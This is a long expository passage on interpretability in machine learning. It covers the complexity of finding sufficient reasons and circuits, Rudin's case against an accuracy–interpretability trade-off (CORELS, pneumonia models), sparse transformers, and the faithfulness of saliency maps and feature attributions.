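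Random forests have a similar problem. A person can follow each tree, but finding a minimal sufficient reason for the trees' majority vote is coNP-hard, even if no tree exceeds a fixed size. The task becomes manageable if the number of trees is also small. Being able to read every part of a model therefore doesn't guarantee that a computer can quickly explain the model's classifications.

### Explaining one case or all cases

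A sufficient reason for one photograph may not apply to the next. Bassan, Amir and Katz also consider global sufficient reasons, which are sets of inputs that determine the class whatever values those inputs have. For the majority classifier, the only global sufficient reason is all three inputs, because each sometimes determines the class. The first two are enough for (1, 1, 0), but the third determines the class whenever the first two disagree.

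One might expect it to be harder to explain every case than a single one. For perceptrons it is, but for the other two kinds of classifier it is easier:

| Smallest sufficient reason | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| For one case | NP-complete | P | Sigma-2-complete |
| For all cases | P | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

This is because a single case can have an enormous number of minimal sufficient reasons, but a classifier has only one minimal global sufficient reason. It consists of exactly those inputs that can change the classification in at least one case. A computer can therefore test the inputs one by one instead of comparing sets of inputs.

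For perceptrons, each test is hard because an input with a small weight may or may not be able to change the output. Suppose a perceptron has weights 10, 20, 30 and 1 and returns 1 if the total is at least 25. The first three inputs can produce totals of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. Adding 1 never raises a total from below 25 to 25 or more, so the fourth input is irrelevant. If the threshold were 31, the fourth input would matter whenever the others added up to 30. With hundreds of weights that are many digits long, determining whether some combination falls just below the threshold is another famous hard problem.

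*Less Is Harder Than More*, by Simas (2026), treats the same question as the practical problem of when an engineer can remove a sensor or a form field without changing any of a system's decisions. Simas proves that checking whether even one input can be removed is coNP-complete if the system is given as a compact circuit instead of a full table of cases. Removing an input safely requires showing that it never affects a decision, while adding one requires no such proof.

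Simas also audited a classifier of handwritten digits that divides each picture into 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On 510 pictures not used in training, 11 blocks were enough to reproduce every classification. Over all 4.3 billion possible combinations of values, 15 were necessary. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two pictures that differ in class but look the same without that block. The larger audit was feasible because the classifier is a decision tree, so a computer can compare its end points in pairs without checking every picture. The table above has a P for decision diagrams for the same reason.

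### Realistic cases and likely reasons

Most of those 4.3 billion combinations look nothing like a digit, so an explanation that has to hold for all of them may include blocks that never matter in practice. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) examine the obvious remedy of considering only completions that a second model classifies as realistic.

Amir and colleagues give the example of a decision tree that tells pictures of 0 from pictures of 1. An ordinary sufficient reason is a set of pixels that fixes the tree's answer whatever the other pixels show, even part of a cat. Limiting the explanation to relevant pictures requires a detector for pictures of 0 and 1. Recognising such pictures among all possible ones can be much harder than telling them apart, so the detector might have to be a deep network. They prove that the difficulty of computing the explanation then depends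 on the detector. Finding a minimal sufficient reason becomes NP-hard, although it is easy for the tree alone.

Another way to relax the demand is to accept reasons that hold with high probability. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026), in *Unifying Formal Explanations*, found a large difference here between explaining one case and explaining a classifier's behaviour on average. The majority classifier illustrates why, if all eight cases are equally likely:

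| Inputs that keep their values | Chance of the same class, for (1, 1, 0) | Average chance over all cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The first | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| The first and third | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

For the single case, keeping the third input as well as the first lowers the chance from 0.75 to 0.5, because the third input counts toward the other class. A method that discards one input at a time can therefore stop too early, at a set that still contains a smaller good one. Keeping more inputs never lowers the average, so discarding one at a time works for the average.

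As a result, a computer can quickly find a minimal global reason of this kind for any classifier that runs quickly, including a deep network, as long as the average is over a fixed dataset. For a single case, the same task is NP-hard for networks and, with independent inputs, even for decision trees. The global result helps an engineer who wants to know which parts of a picture a network generally relies on. It is less helpful to a patient asking about one mole, because an average over thousands of photographs may not describe the photograph of that mole.

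### Finding circuits inside a network

The queries so far concern a network's inputs. Researchers ask similar questions about circuits, sets of units that together produce some behaviour. A circuit is sufficient for a picture if the network still gives the same output when every other unit is switched off.

Adolfi and colleagues proved that finding a sufficient circuit of limited size is NP-complete for one picture and Sigma-2-complete if the circuit must work for every possible picture. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output for one picture is also NP-complete. The difficulty remains when the network is shallow, and also when the circuit only has to be close to the smallest possible size.

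The problem for a single picture still has a practical advantage over the problem for all pictures, because a computer can quickly translate it into the question of whether a logical formula can be true. Engineers have developed programs for that question that often work well, even though the worst cases are hard. Adolfi and colleagues found no such translation for circuits that must work for every picture.

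Some useful questions about units are easy to answer. To find units that respond strongly to every picture in one set and weakly to every picture in another, a computer only has to run the network on the pictures and compare the results. For example, it can be easy to find a unit that distinguishes pictures with snow from pictures without it, even when it is hard to find the smallest group of units that accounts for the label "ski resort".

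Adolfi and colleagues also describe a compromise, the quasi-minimal circuit. It is sufficient and contains at least one unit that it cannot lose, though it may contain many superfluous ones. A computer can find one quickly by putting all the units in order and looking for a point where switching off one more changes the output from right to wrong. The output is right with no units off, so such a point must exist if it is wrong with all of them off. Repeatedly halving the range finds one in about 20 tests for a million units.

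Many existing methods go through a network one part at a time and remove each part if the output hardly changes without it. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but are unlikely to find truly minimal ones. They argue that this helps explain why some published circuits match a network on test data but not elsewhere. The explanation is plausible, but a theorem about the hardest cases cannot establish why a method failed on a particular network.

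### Hard for a computer, easy for a person

Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition captures what people mean by interpretability, and the museum network shows why. Finding its smallest change is hard if the museum is large. Yet a visitor could understand the network in a minute, since each hidden unit stands for one corridor and is on when that corridor has no guard. Beisbart's account ties understanding to "what if" questions. By that standard the visitor understands a good deal, because they can say what happens if a guard leaves, even though they can't say how few guards would be enough.

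An explanation can also be easy to compute but hard to understand. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a perceptron's classification is in P, and a computer can do it quickly even with 10,000 inputs. But the reason might be a list of 6,000 inputs, which is too many for anyone to take in.

Even a classifier that belongs to a hard class can be easy to explain completely. Suppose a multilayer network returns 1 when the number of white pixels in a picture is odd. Someone who knows this can immediately answer all four queries for any picture. Flipping any pixel changes the output, the only sufficient reason is the whole picture, and half of the completions give 1 as long as at least one pixel is free. The hardness results concern algorithms that must work for every network of a given kind, including the hardest to explain. They don't show that a particular trained network, such as ResNet-50,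 is hard to explain.

Training might produce networks with a regular structure that makes the queries easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the mixed record of existing methods counts against it. If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems still rule out a general program that takes any network and any picture and always returns the smallest sufficient reason quickly. An engineer who wants guaranteed explanations must accept long running times, use small networks or ask less ambitious questions.

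### Circuits with a proof

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), gives an idea of what is currently feasible. They searched for circuits whose outputs stay close to the whole network's for every picture in a small neighbourhood of the given ones. Such a neighbourhood contains infinitely many pictures, so testing cannot cover it, and they instead used a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a network's output stays within certain limits for a whole range of inputs.

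The method places a copy of the circuit beside the full network and feeds both the same picture. The verifier tries to prove that their scores never differ by more than a set tolerance. Starting from the whole network, the search removes one part at a time and puts the part back unless the proof succeeds. Hadad and colleagues compared this with a search that tests each removal on sample pictures. The parts were single units for the digit classifier, and for the other networks they were filters, the small sets of weights that slide across an image.

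| Pictures | Parts in a proved circuit | Time with samples | Time with proofs | Sample-based circuits that held throughout the neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 19 | 0.23 seconds | 50 minutes | 46.5% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 16 | 0.31 seconds | 10 minutes | 19.2% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 30 | 0.11 seconds | 17 minutes | 27.6% |
| TaxiNet (views from a taxiing aircraft) | 7 | 0.01 seconds | 3 minutes | 9.5% |

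The proved circuits held in every case by design and were only slightly larger than the others, but proving them took thousands of times longer. The low figures in the last column matter for larger networks, where researchers usually find circuits by testing on samples, because a circuit can agree with the network on every test picture but disagree on an almost identical one.

A search that removes parts one at a time can also stop too early. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy circuit that returns 1 if an odd number of its units are on. One unit copies x2 and two others both copy x1. The two copies of x1 cancel out, so the output is always x2. Removing any one unit can change the output, but removing both copies of x1 does not. A search that tries only single removals would therefore keep all three units, although the copy of x2 is enough. Hadad and colleagues prove that this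 cannot happen if the guarantee also covers a wide enough range of values for the parts outside the circuit.

Some small sets of parts break the match when all the parts in the set are removed together. Every valid circuit must contain at least one part from each of these sets, which gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest possible circuit. In some runs, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of exactly this size, which proves that no smaller one exists. So a computer can sometimes solve a problem of this kind exactly, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

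These networks are small models that are standard in verification research, and the proved circuits in the table have between 7 and 30 parts. In a related test on CIFAR-10, where the guarantee covered changes in the parts outside the circuit, the circuits averaged about 66 filters and took 90 minutes each. ResNet-50 has 64 filters in its first layer. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers are still limited for state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to reach larger networks as verifiers improve.

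## Does accuracy have to cost interpretability?

If explaining a deep network takes too long, an engineer can train a simpler model instead, such as a short list of rules that a person can follow. Many people expect such a model to be less accurate. In 2016 the US defence research agency DARPA illustrated this with a graph on which accuracy falls as models become easier to explain. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that the graph had no units on its axes and was not based on data.

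### What the trade-off amounts to

Let F be the set of all models an engineer could train, and let G contain only those that a person can follow. Let L(f) be the share of cases that a model f gets wrong. Every model in G is also in F, so

(lowest L in G) ≥ (lowest L in F)

Restricting the choice to models that people can follow therefore never improves the best available result. But the result can stay the same, because the best model may be one that people can follow. The inequality doesn't show how large the gap is for any real problem, so someone has to measure it.

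With limited data, restricting the class can even improve predictions in practice, because engineers choose models by how well they fit the training cases. Suppose 80% of patients with a certain symptom have a disease, but only 20% of patients without it do. The records contain hundreds of irrelevant details. A flexible model might memorise every record and give each new patient the diagnosis of the most similar old one, which gets every training case right. But even if the old patient always matches the new one on the symptom, their diagnoses agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The rule "disease if the symptom is present, otherwise not" is right 80% of the time for both old and new patients. This rule is also in F, so the inequality still holds, but an engineer who looked only at the training cases would choose the worse model.

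### Many models with nearly the same accuracy

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her case is strongest for data tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. On such data, she reports, deep networks often do no better than logistic regression or short lists of rules. She calls a model interpretable if its form is restricted in a way that makes it useful to people or keeps it consistent with what experts know, and she accepts that the right restriction differs from field to field.

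Her explanation for why accurate simple models exist starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noted in 2001 that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in F for which

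L(f) ≤ L(best model) + θ

Here L is the error on the training data, and θ is a tolerance the engineer chooses. If the best model gets 30 of 100 cases wrong and θ is 0.02, the set contains every model with at most 32 errors.

A large set of models that are all nearly as accurate as the best one is likely to contain neighbourhoods of similar models. Simple functions can often come close to complicated ones, as a smooth curve can follow a wiggly one. If a simple function lies close enough to the centre of a neighbourhood, it is also in the set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best model.

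The argument depends on that "if", because a Rashomon set could contain a million models that no one can interpret. Measuring the set is difficult, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier test. If several standard methods perform about equally well on a dataset, the set may be large, and a search for a simple model is more likely to succeed. They also fitted decision trees of increasing depth, or polynomials of increasing degree, to 52 public datasets. In all 52, added complexity at first reduced the error on the training data and then made little difference.

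*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes this pattern partly to noise in the data. If two people have the same age and criminal record but only one is arrested again, no model that uses only age and record can predict both outcomes correctly. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) contrasts such problems with image recognition, where a photograph of a chair always contains a chair. She agrees that very complex networks dominate vision and language, but says they have made no progress on many noisy problems "because they can't".

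That claim is too strong. Noise limits accuracy, but nobody knows exactly where the limit is, and methods with similar scores may all have missed the same pattern. Noise also doesn't guarantee a good simple model, because the inputs have to be ones from which a simple model can be built. Two moles can look alike although only one is malignant, so diagnosis from photographs is noisy in Rudin's sense, but a short rule about individual pixels would still be useless.

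### Predicting reoffending with three rules

Rudin's best-known example comes from a program called CORELS, which Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) describe in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*. It looks for the list of rules that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.005, an extra rule has to correct at least 0.5% of the training cases, or about 31 of 6,217 people. There are too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can skip most of them by proving that they cannot be the best. The list it returns scores at least as well on this measure as any other list made from the same candidate rules.

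The data covered 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida, of whom 46% faced a new charge within two years. CORELS typically produced this list:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 or 22 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
- Otherwise, predict none.

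Such lists predicted correctly for 66.5% of people not used in training. COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use, draws on more than 130 factors and was correct for 66.0%. Predicting "none" for everyone would have been correct for about 54%. Angelino and colleagues also tried eight other methods, including random forests, and found no significant differences in accuracy.

This is good evidence against paying for COMPAS, but weak evidence about deep networks. None of the eight methods was a deep network, and they used just 13 yes-or-no facts about each person, which left few patterns for a flexible method to find. COMPAS is opaque because it is secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it.

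FICO, a US credit-scoring company, held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted who would default and then explain it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that a single decision tree reached about 72% accuracy on the competition's credit data, comparable to the best results from deep learning and from boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees.

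Simple models can also compare better with complex ones in use than in tests, because they need fewer inputs that someone could enter incorrectly. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has about a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 - 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 3% for a form with three entries.

People can also use a readable model to find faults in the data. Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City from records that went back to the nineteenth century. On a fixed dataset, the methods she tried differed in accuracy by at most 1%. But power engineers could comment on the readable models, and their comments helped the team correct the dataset and redefine the problem, which improved the predictions significantly.

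Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, which would require anyone deploying a black box to prove that no such model exists. Hardly anyone could meet that requirement. CORELS can prove that no rule list is better for a particular set of rules and training data, but another kind of interpretable model might be. Rudin's weaker proposal is that organisations report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, which would at least produce the missing measurements.

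### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

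Another system in the project was less accurate but learned rules that people could read. One rule was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern appeared in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the care that kept these patients alive.

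The researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for example by retraining without the asthma information, but they worried that the networks might have learned other patterns of this kind, perhaps about pregnant women, that nobody would notice. So they chose logistic regression and accepted its lower accuracy. Testing the networks on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The patients with asthma had received the same intensive care there, so the asthma pattern made the predictions look more accurate.

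Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and used additive models. An additive model computes

score = b + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + ... + fn(xn)

where each x is one fact about the patient and each f is a curve learned from the data. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. A doctor can see the whole effect of age on the score in one graph. A second version adds terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, which people can view as heat maps. For pneumonia it had 46 single terms and 10 pairs. Caruana and colleagues also predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days.

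| Model | AUC, death from pneumonia | AUC, return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| Additive model | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

The additive models did best on pneumonia, and the version with pairs practically tied with boosted trees on the second task. The table doesn't include a neural network, but the 1990s network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this pneumonia dataset, which would put it at about 0.86, level with the additive model with pairs. The project gave up some accuracy in the 1990s, but a more accurate readable model would have made that unnecessary on this dataset.

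The additive model learned the asthma pattern too, but the pattern had its own graph, which a doctor could delete or redraw. Two other graphs showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease and those with a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. In an ordinary network, the effect of asthma could depend on the other 45 facts, so no single graph would show it.

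Nobody can keep all 56 of the additive model's graphs in mind at once. In Zerilli's terms, the model is intelligible part by part, but only the three-rule list is also fathomable as a whole. Rudin calls both models interpretable.

The curves in an additive model can be small neural networks. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) show in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* that a computer can efficiently find the smallest set of inputs that is enough to determine such a model's prediction. A neural network can therefore be interpretable if engineers restrict how its inputs combine.

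### Prototypes for pictures

An additive model of a photograph would need a graph for every pixel, and no one could interpret them. For images, Rudin recommends a different restriction, modelled on how bird experts point to parts of a picture and say what each resembles. A prototype network first processes the image with ordinary deep layers. An added layer then compares parts of the image with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that the network selected during training. Each class's score is a weighted sum of these similarities. In Rudin's example, the network labels a bird a clay-coloured sparrow because its head, throat and feathers resemble those of clay-coloured sparrows in the training pictures.

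The comparisons are part of the calculation that produces the network's answer, not an explanation that another program adds afterwards. Rudin reports that prototype networks are about as accurate as the networks they came from, but gives no figures. A person can see which part of the picture matched which prototype, but not why the match counted as close, because the deep layers that compute the similarity are as hard to follow as before. For example, if the similarity score for a throat depended on the colour of the background, the result would still be shown as a matching throat.

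Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, agrees with Rudin that nobody has established the trade-off rigorously, but sees much evidence for it. Elton notes that most of the best vision systems are not interpretable in the sense Rudin requires. In her 2025 remarks, Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate in vision and language, which narrows the disagreement. It remains open whether a restricted network can match them and still be understandable in more than its last step.

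### Can a complex world have a short description?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, give a reason to expect a lasting gap. They think people meaningfully understand something only if they have a compact description of it. Many computer scientists share this view. *Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) illustrates it with Kepler, who reduced two decades of planetary observations to three laws.

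Some tasks allow a short description. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparable set of rules for Go. Lillicrap and Kording think that Go needs very many rules, and that any small set of them would leave out much useful information. Recognising objects may be similar. People know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them, but they can't derive these facts from a general principle. A network that recognises thousands of things has to store many such details, so a short description would leave out information the network needs.

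As evidence, they note that engineers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet below about 100,000 parameters, and that nobody could understand even the compressed versions. They conclude that people should try to understand the design, the loss and the learning rule, which fit into fewer than 100 lines of code.

The figure of 100,000 reflects the methods of the time, and a shorter description might still exist. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand such a network, and suggest looking for a proof of impossibility if they can't. Still, the argument makes it unlikely that a list of rules short enough for an index card could sort photographs into 1,000 classes as well as a deep network does. Three rules were enough for the Florida data, but that was because the recorded facts left so much about the future undetermined.

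Their argument is weaker if understanding does not require a short description of the whole. Nobody can compress an encyclopedia into a page without losing most of its facts, but anyone can look up "balloon" and understand the entry. A network whose description is too long to be fathomable could still be intelligible in the same way, if it stored its knowledge in separate parts that people could find.

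### Networks with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to build networks with separable parts. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero, so each unit was connected to only a few others.

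They then gave the models 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as choosing a single or a double quotation mark to close a piece of text. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they froze everything else at its average value. When sparse and dense models had equal loss on their training task, predicting code, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller.

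The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit responds to any opening quotation mark, and a second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later component uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute this average and cause the model to close a nested list with only one bracket. The model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. On Beisbart's account, this is strong evidence of understanding, because the researchers used their explanation to infer what would happen in a case they had not yet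 tried.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. So the trade-off is partly between interpretability and computing power. With enough computing power, an engineer could build a sparse model as good as a given dense one, at least at this scale, but if computing power is fixed, the sparse model will be less capable.

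Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models of this kind ever to match the strongest models. They had not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. They also doubt that a circuit's size fully captures how easy it is to understand. They chose three circuits because they looked simple, and working out each one by hand took about a day. In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions.

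Later work supports the claim that sparsity makes models easier to read. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, which is not true of dense models. Sparsity would still help even if Cammarata is right, in the 2026 dispute over single units, that most units in dense models have one main job. Following a classification also requires tracing the connections between units, and sparse models have far fewer of them.

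### Understanding the brain through a model nobody fully understands

Neuroscientists use deep networks as models of the brain, and some philosophers worry that they are replacing one black box with another. Mazviita Chirimuuta argues that models of neural systems are either easy to understand or accurate, but not both. One of her examples is decoding arm movements from brain activity. A formula from 1986 is easy to understand but represents the brain inaccurately, while a recurrent network from 2012 predicts well but is opaque. Even if someone wrote out the network's equations, she argues, they would have too many terms for a scientist to get a feel for how the system behaves.

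Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, grant that accurate models may be harder to understand, but deny that scientists who use them must therefore understand the brain less well. Understanding a model is different from understanding a phenomenon with the model's help. In their view, people understand a phenomenon to the extent that they can roughly predict it, answer many questions about it, and control it or say how one could.

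They illustrate this with two imaginary scientists, Bob and Alice, who study a behaviour that depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them, and he understands it perfectly. Alice's model includes all five with different weights, but she forgets the fifth and sometimes mixes up the weights of the others. Suppose the true weights are 0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the factors have the values 1, 1, 4, 2 and 1, so the correct result is 5.0. Bob predicts 2. Alice predicts 4.9, or 5.2 if she also swaps the first and third weights. Alice's understanding is more useful than Bob's, even though it is incomplete, because her model is better.

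The example shows that someone can have one kind of understanding without the other, but it measures understanding by prediction alone, and critics such as Chirimuuta deny that prediction is enough. Alice also knows which factor each term in her model stands for, an advantage that users of deep networks usually lack. Crook and Kästner accept that whether scientists gain deeper understanding from complex models is an empirical question.

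One of their cases, on working memory, is more persuasive. Researchers trained recurrent networks to remember items during a delay. Some networks included short-term changes in connection strength, which may also help the brain remember. Both kinds worked despite distractions, but the networks with changing connections held up better when the researchers removed connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex in primates. The researchers learned something about a possible mechanism of memory by comparing the two designs, without needing to know what every parameter did.

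Rudin disputes the claim that a model people can follow must be less accurate. Crook and Kästner concede that it may be, and their own claim is about what scientists can learn from a model when they also use experiments and other models. That kind of learning does not help a defendant who wants to know why a program predicted that they would reoffend, or a dermatologist deciding whether to trust a score, because both need to understand the model itself.

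A model can also be fully interpretable in Rudin's sense and still teach people little about the world. Rudin warns that the variables in a reoffending model don't necessarily cause crime. Anyone can read the asthma graph in the pneumonia model, but a reader who took it as a fact about asthma would be wrong.

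## Do explanation methods let people understand a network's classifications?

An engineer who cannot find an interpretable model that is accurate enough can keep the deep network and add post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training to explain the network's classifications. For images, the explanation is often a heat map, which colours each part of a picture by its estimated importance. A dermatologist could use the map to check whether a score of 0.9 came from the mole or from the ruler beside it. This helps only if the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network computes, and if people draw the right conclusions from it.

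### How to compute a heat map

The simplest heat map reuses backpropagation, with the weights fixed, to calculate how much one class's score would change if each pixel became slightly brighter. These slopes, together called the gradient, determine the colours of the map. Such a map is one kind of feature attribution, which assigns a number to each feature of an input, such as a pixel in an image or a loan applicant's income.

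*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several variants. One multiplies each pixel's slope by the pixel's value. Another, integrated gradients, gradually turns a baseline, such as an all-black picture, into the real picture. It averages each pixel's slope along the way and multiplies that average by the pixel's total change.

Take a picture of three pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and a network that computes the score

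s = 1 - max(0, 1 - x1 - x2) + 0.5 × x3

For the picture (1, 1, 0), the ReLU receives -1 and returns 0, so the score is 1. A tiny change in either of the first two pixels doesn't change the score, so their slopes are 0. The third pixel's slope is 0.5. On the way from black to this picture, the first two pixels each have a slope of 1 until both reach 0.5, and 0 after that, so their average slope is 0.5.

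| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The gradient map highlights only the black pixel, the second map is blank, and integrated gradients highlights the two white pixels. All three are correct calculations, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the score responds to tiny changes in this picture, while integrated gradients divides the difference between this picture's score and a black picture's score among the pixels. Either white pixel would have been enough without the other, since (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) also score 1, but none of the maps shows this.

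### Short explanations are often less faithful

LIME, the method introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, needs no slopes. It hides parts of the picture, runs the network on the altered copies, and fits a simple weighted sum to the scores, giving the most weight to copies that resemble the original. In the example, let z1 be 1 if the first pixel stays white and 0 if LIME blacks it out, and likewise for z2. The network's score is 1 for every copy except the one with both pixels blacked out, which scores 0. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting explanations of each length are:

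| Explanation | Terms besides the constant | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| 0.5 + 0.5 × z1 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.25 + 0.5 × z1 + 0.5 × z2 | 2 | 0.0625 |
| z1 + z2 - z1 × z2 | 3 | 0 |

LIME would return something like the third row. Blacking out one pixel doesn't change the score, but a reader of that row would conclude that it lowers the score by half a point.

Søgaard thinks that anyone who explains a large network faces this trade-off. He compares it to summarising *The Lord of the Rings*, where half a page has to leave out more than a full page does. The task is then to minimise

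(difference from the network) + λ × (size of the explanation)

where λ is the price of making the explanation longer. Heat maps are at the short end, because Søgaard treats them as tiny linear models with one number per input. Engineers can also shrink the network itself, sometimes removing 19 of every 20 parameters with little loss of accuracy, but a network that started with a million would still have 50,000.

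Some explanations are both short and accurate, such as the trigonometric formula for the modular-addition network. An explanation has to sacrifice faithfulness for brevity only when the network has no short description or nobody has found one.

### Does the map depend on the network?

Nobody has a correct heat map for ResNet-50 to check others against. Adebayo and colleagues therefore tested the more modest requirement that a heat map explaining a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned.

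Researchers tested explanation maps by replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and comparing the maps at each stage. In a separate test, they trained networks on pictures with shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, so they reproduced more than 95% of them on the training pictures but did no better than guessing on new pictures.

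Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which uses slopes for the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using a network.

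In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the positive and negative values were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers became random, but the outline of a bird remained visible long afterwards. The outline remained because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose a picture has three pixels with values 1, 1 and 0, and random weights give them slopes of 0.3, -0.8 and 0.5. The products are 0.3, -0.8 and 0. A black pixel has the value 0, so its product is 0 whatever the weights are. A white digit on a black background will therefore show up in the map of any network, including an untrained one.

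The result of the test also depends on the pictures. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted that object, and its maps for a trained network looked clearly different from those for a random one. When a photograph has a single central object, the maps for both networks may fall on it, so failing the original test doesn't prove that a method is useless.

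Engineers still test heat maps by checking whether they change when the network's weights are randomised, but passing this test doesn't prove much. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents HiT, an image classifier that produces its own heat maps. The maps changed a great deal when the researchers randomised the weights, and they took this as a sign that the highlighted regions are the ones the model really uses. But a method that drew every correct map upside down would pass the same test.

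### What an attribution leaves open

Integrated gradients and a method called SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features, are popular partly because they meet two conditions. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, define them as follows:

- A method is complete if the attributions add up to the score for this input minus the average score for the baseline.
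- A method is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

In the three-pixel example, integrated gradients gives 0.5 + 0.5 + 0 = 1, which is the picture's score minus the black picture's score.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a method meeting these conditions cannot reliably be used to tell whether raising a feature would raise the score, or whether small changes in the feature affect the score at all. To see why, suppose a lender's model uses only income, the baseline income is 0, and the applicant's income is 1 on some scale.

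| Model | Score up to x = 0.5 | Score above x = 0.5 | Attribution at x = 1 | Effect of slightly more income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | x | 1 | Score rises |
| B | 3x | 2 - x | 1 | Score falls |
| C | -x | x - 1 | 0 | Score rises |

Every complete method gives income the same attribution in A and B, because both scores rise from 0 at the baseline to 1 for the applicant. An applicant who saw only that number could not tell whether to report more income or less. In C the attribution is 0, although income is the only input the model uses.

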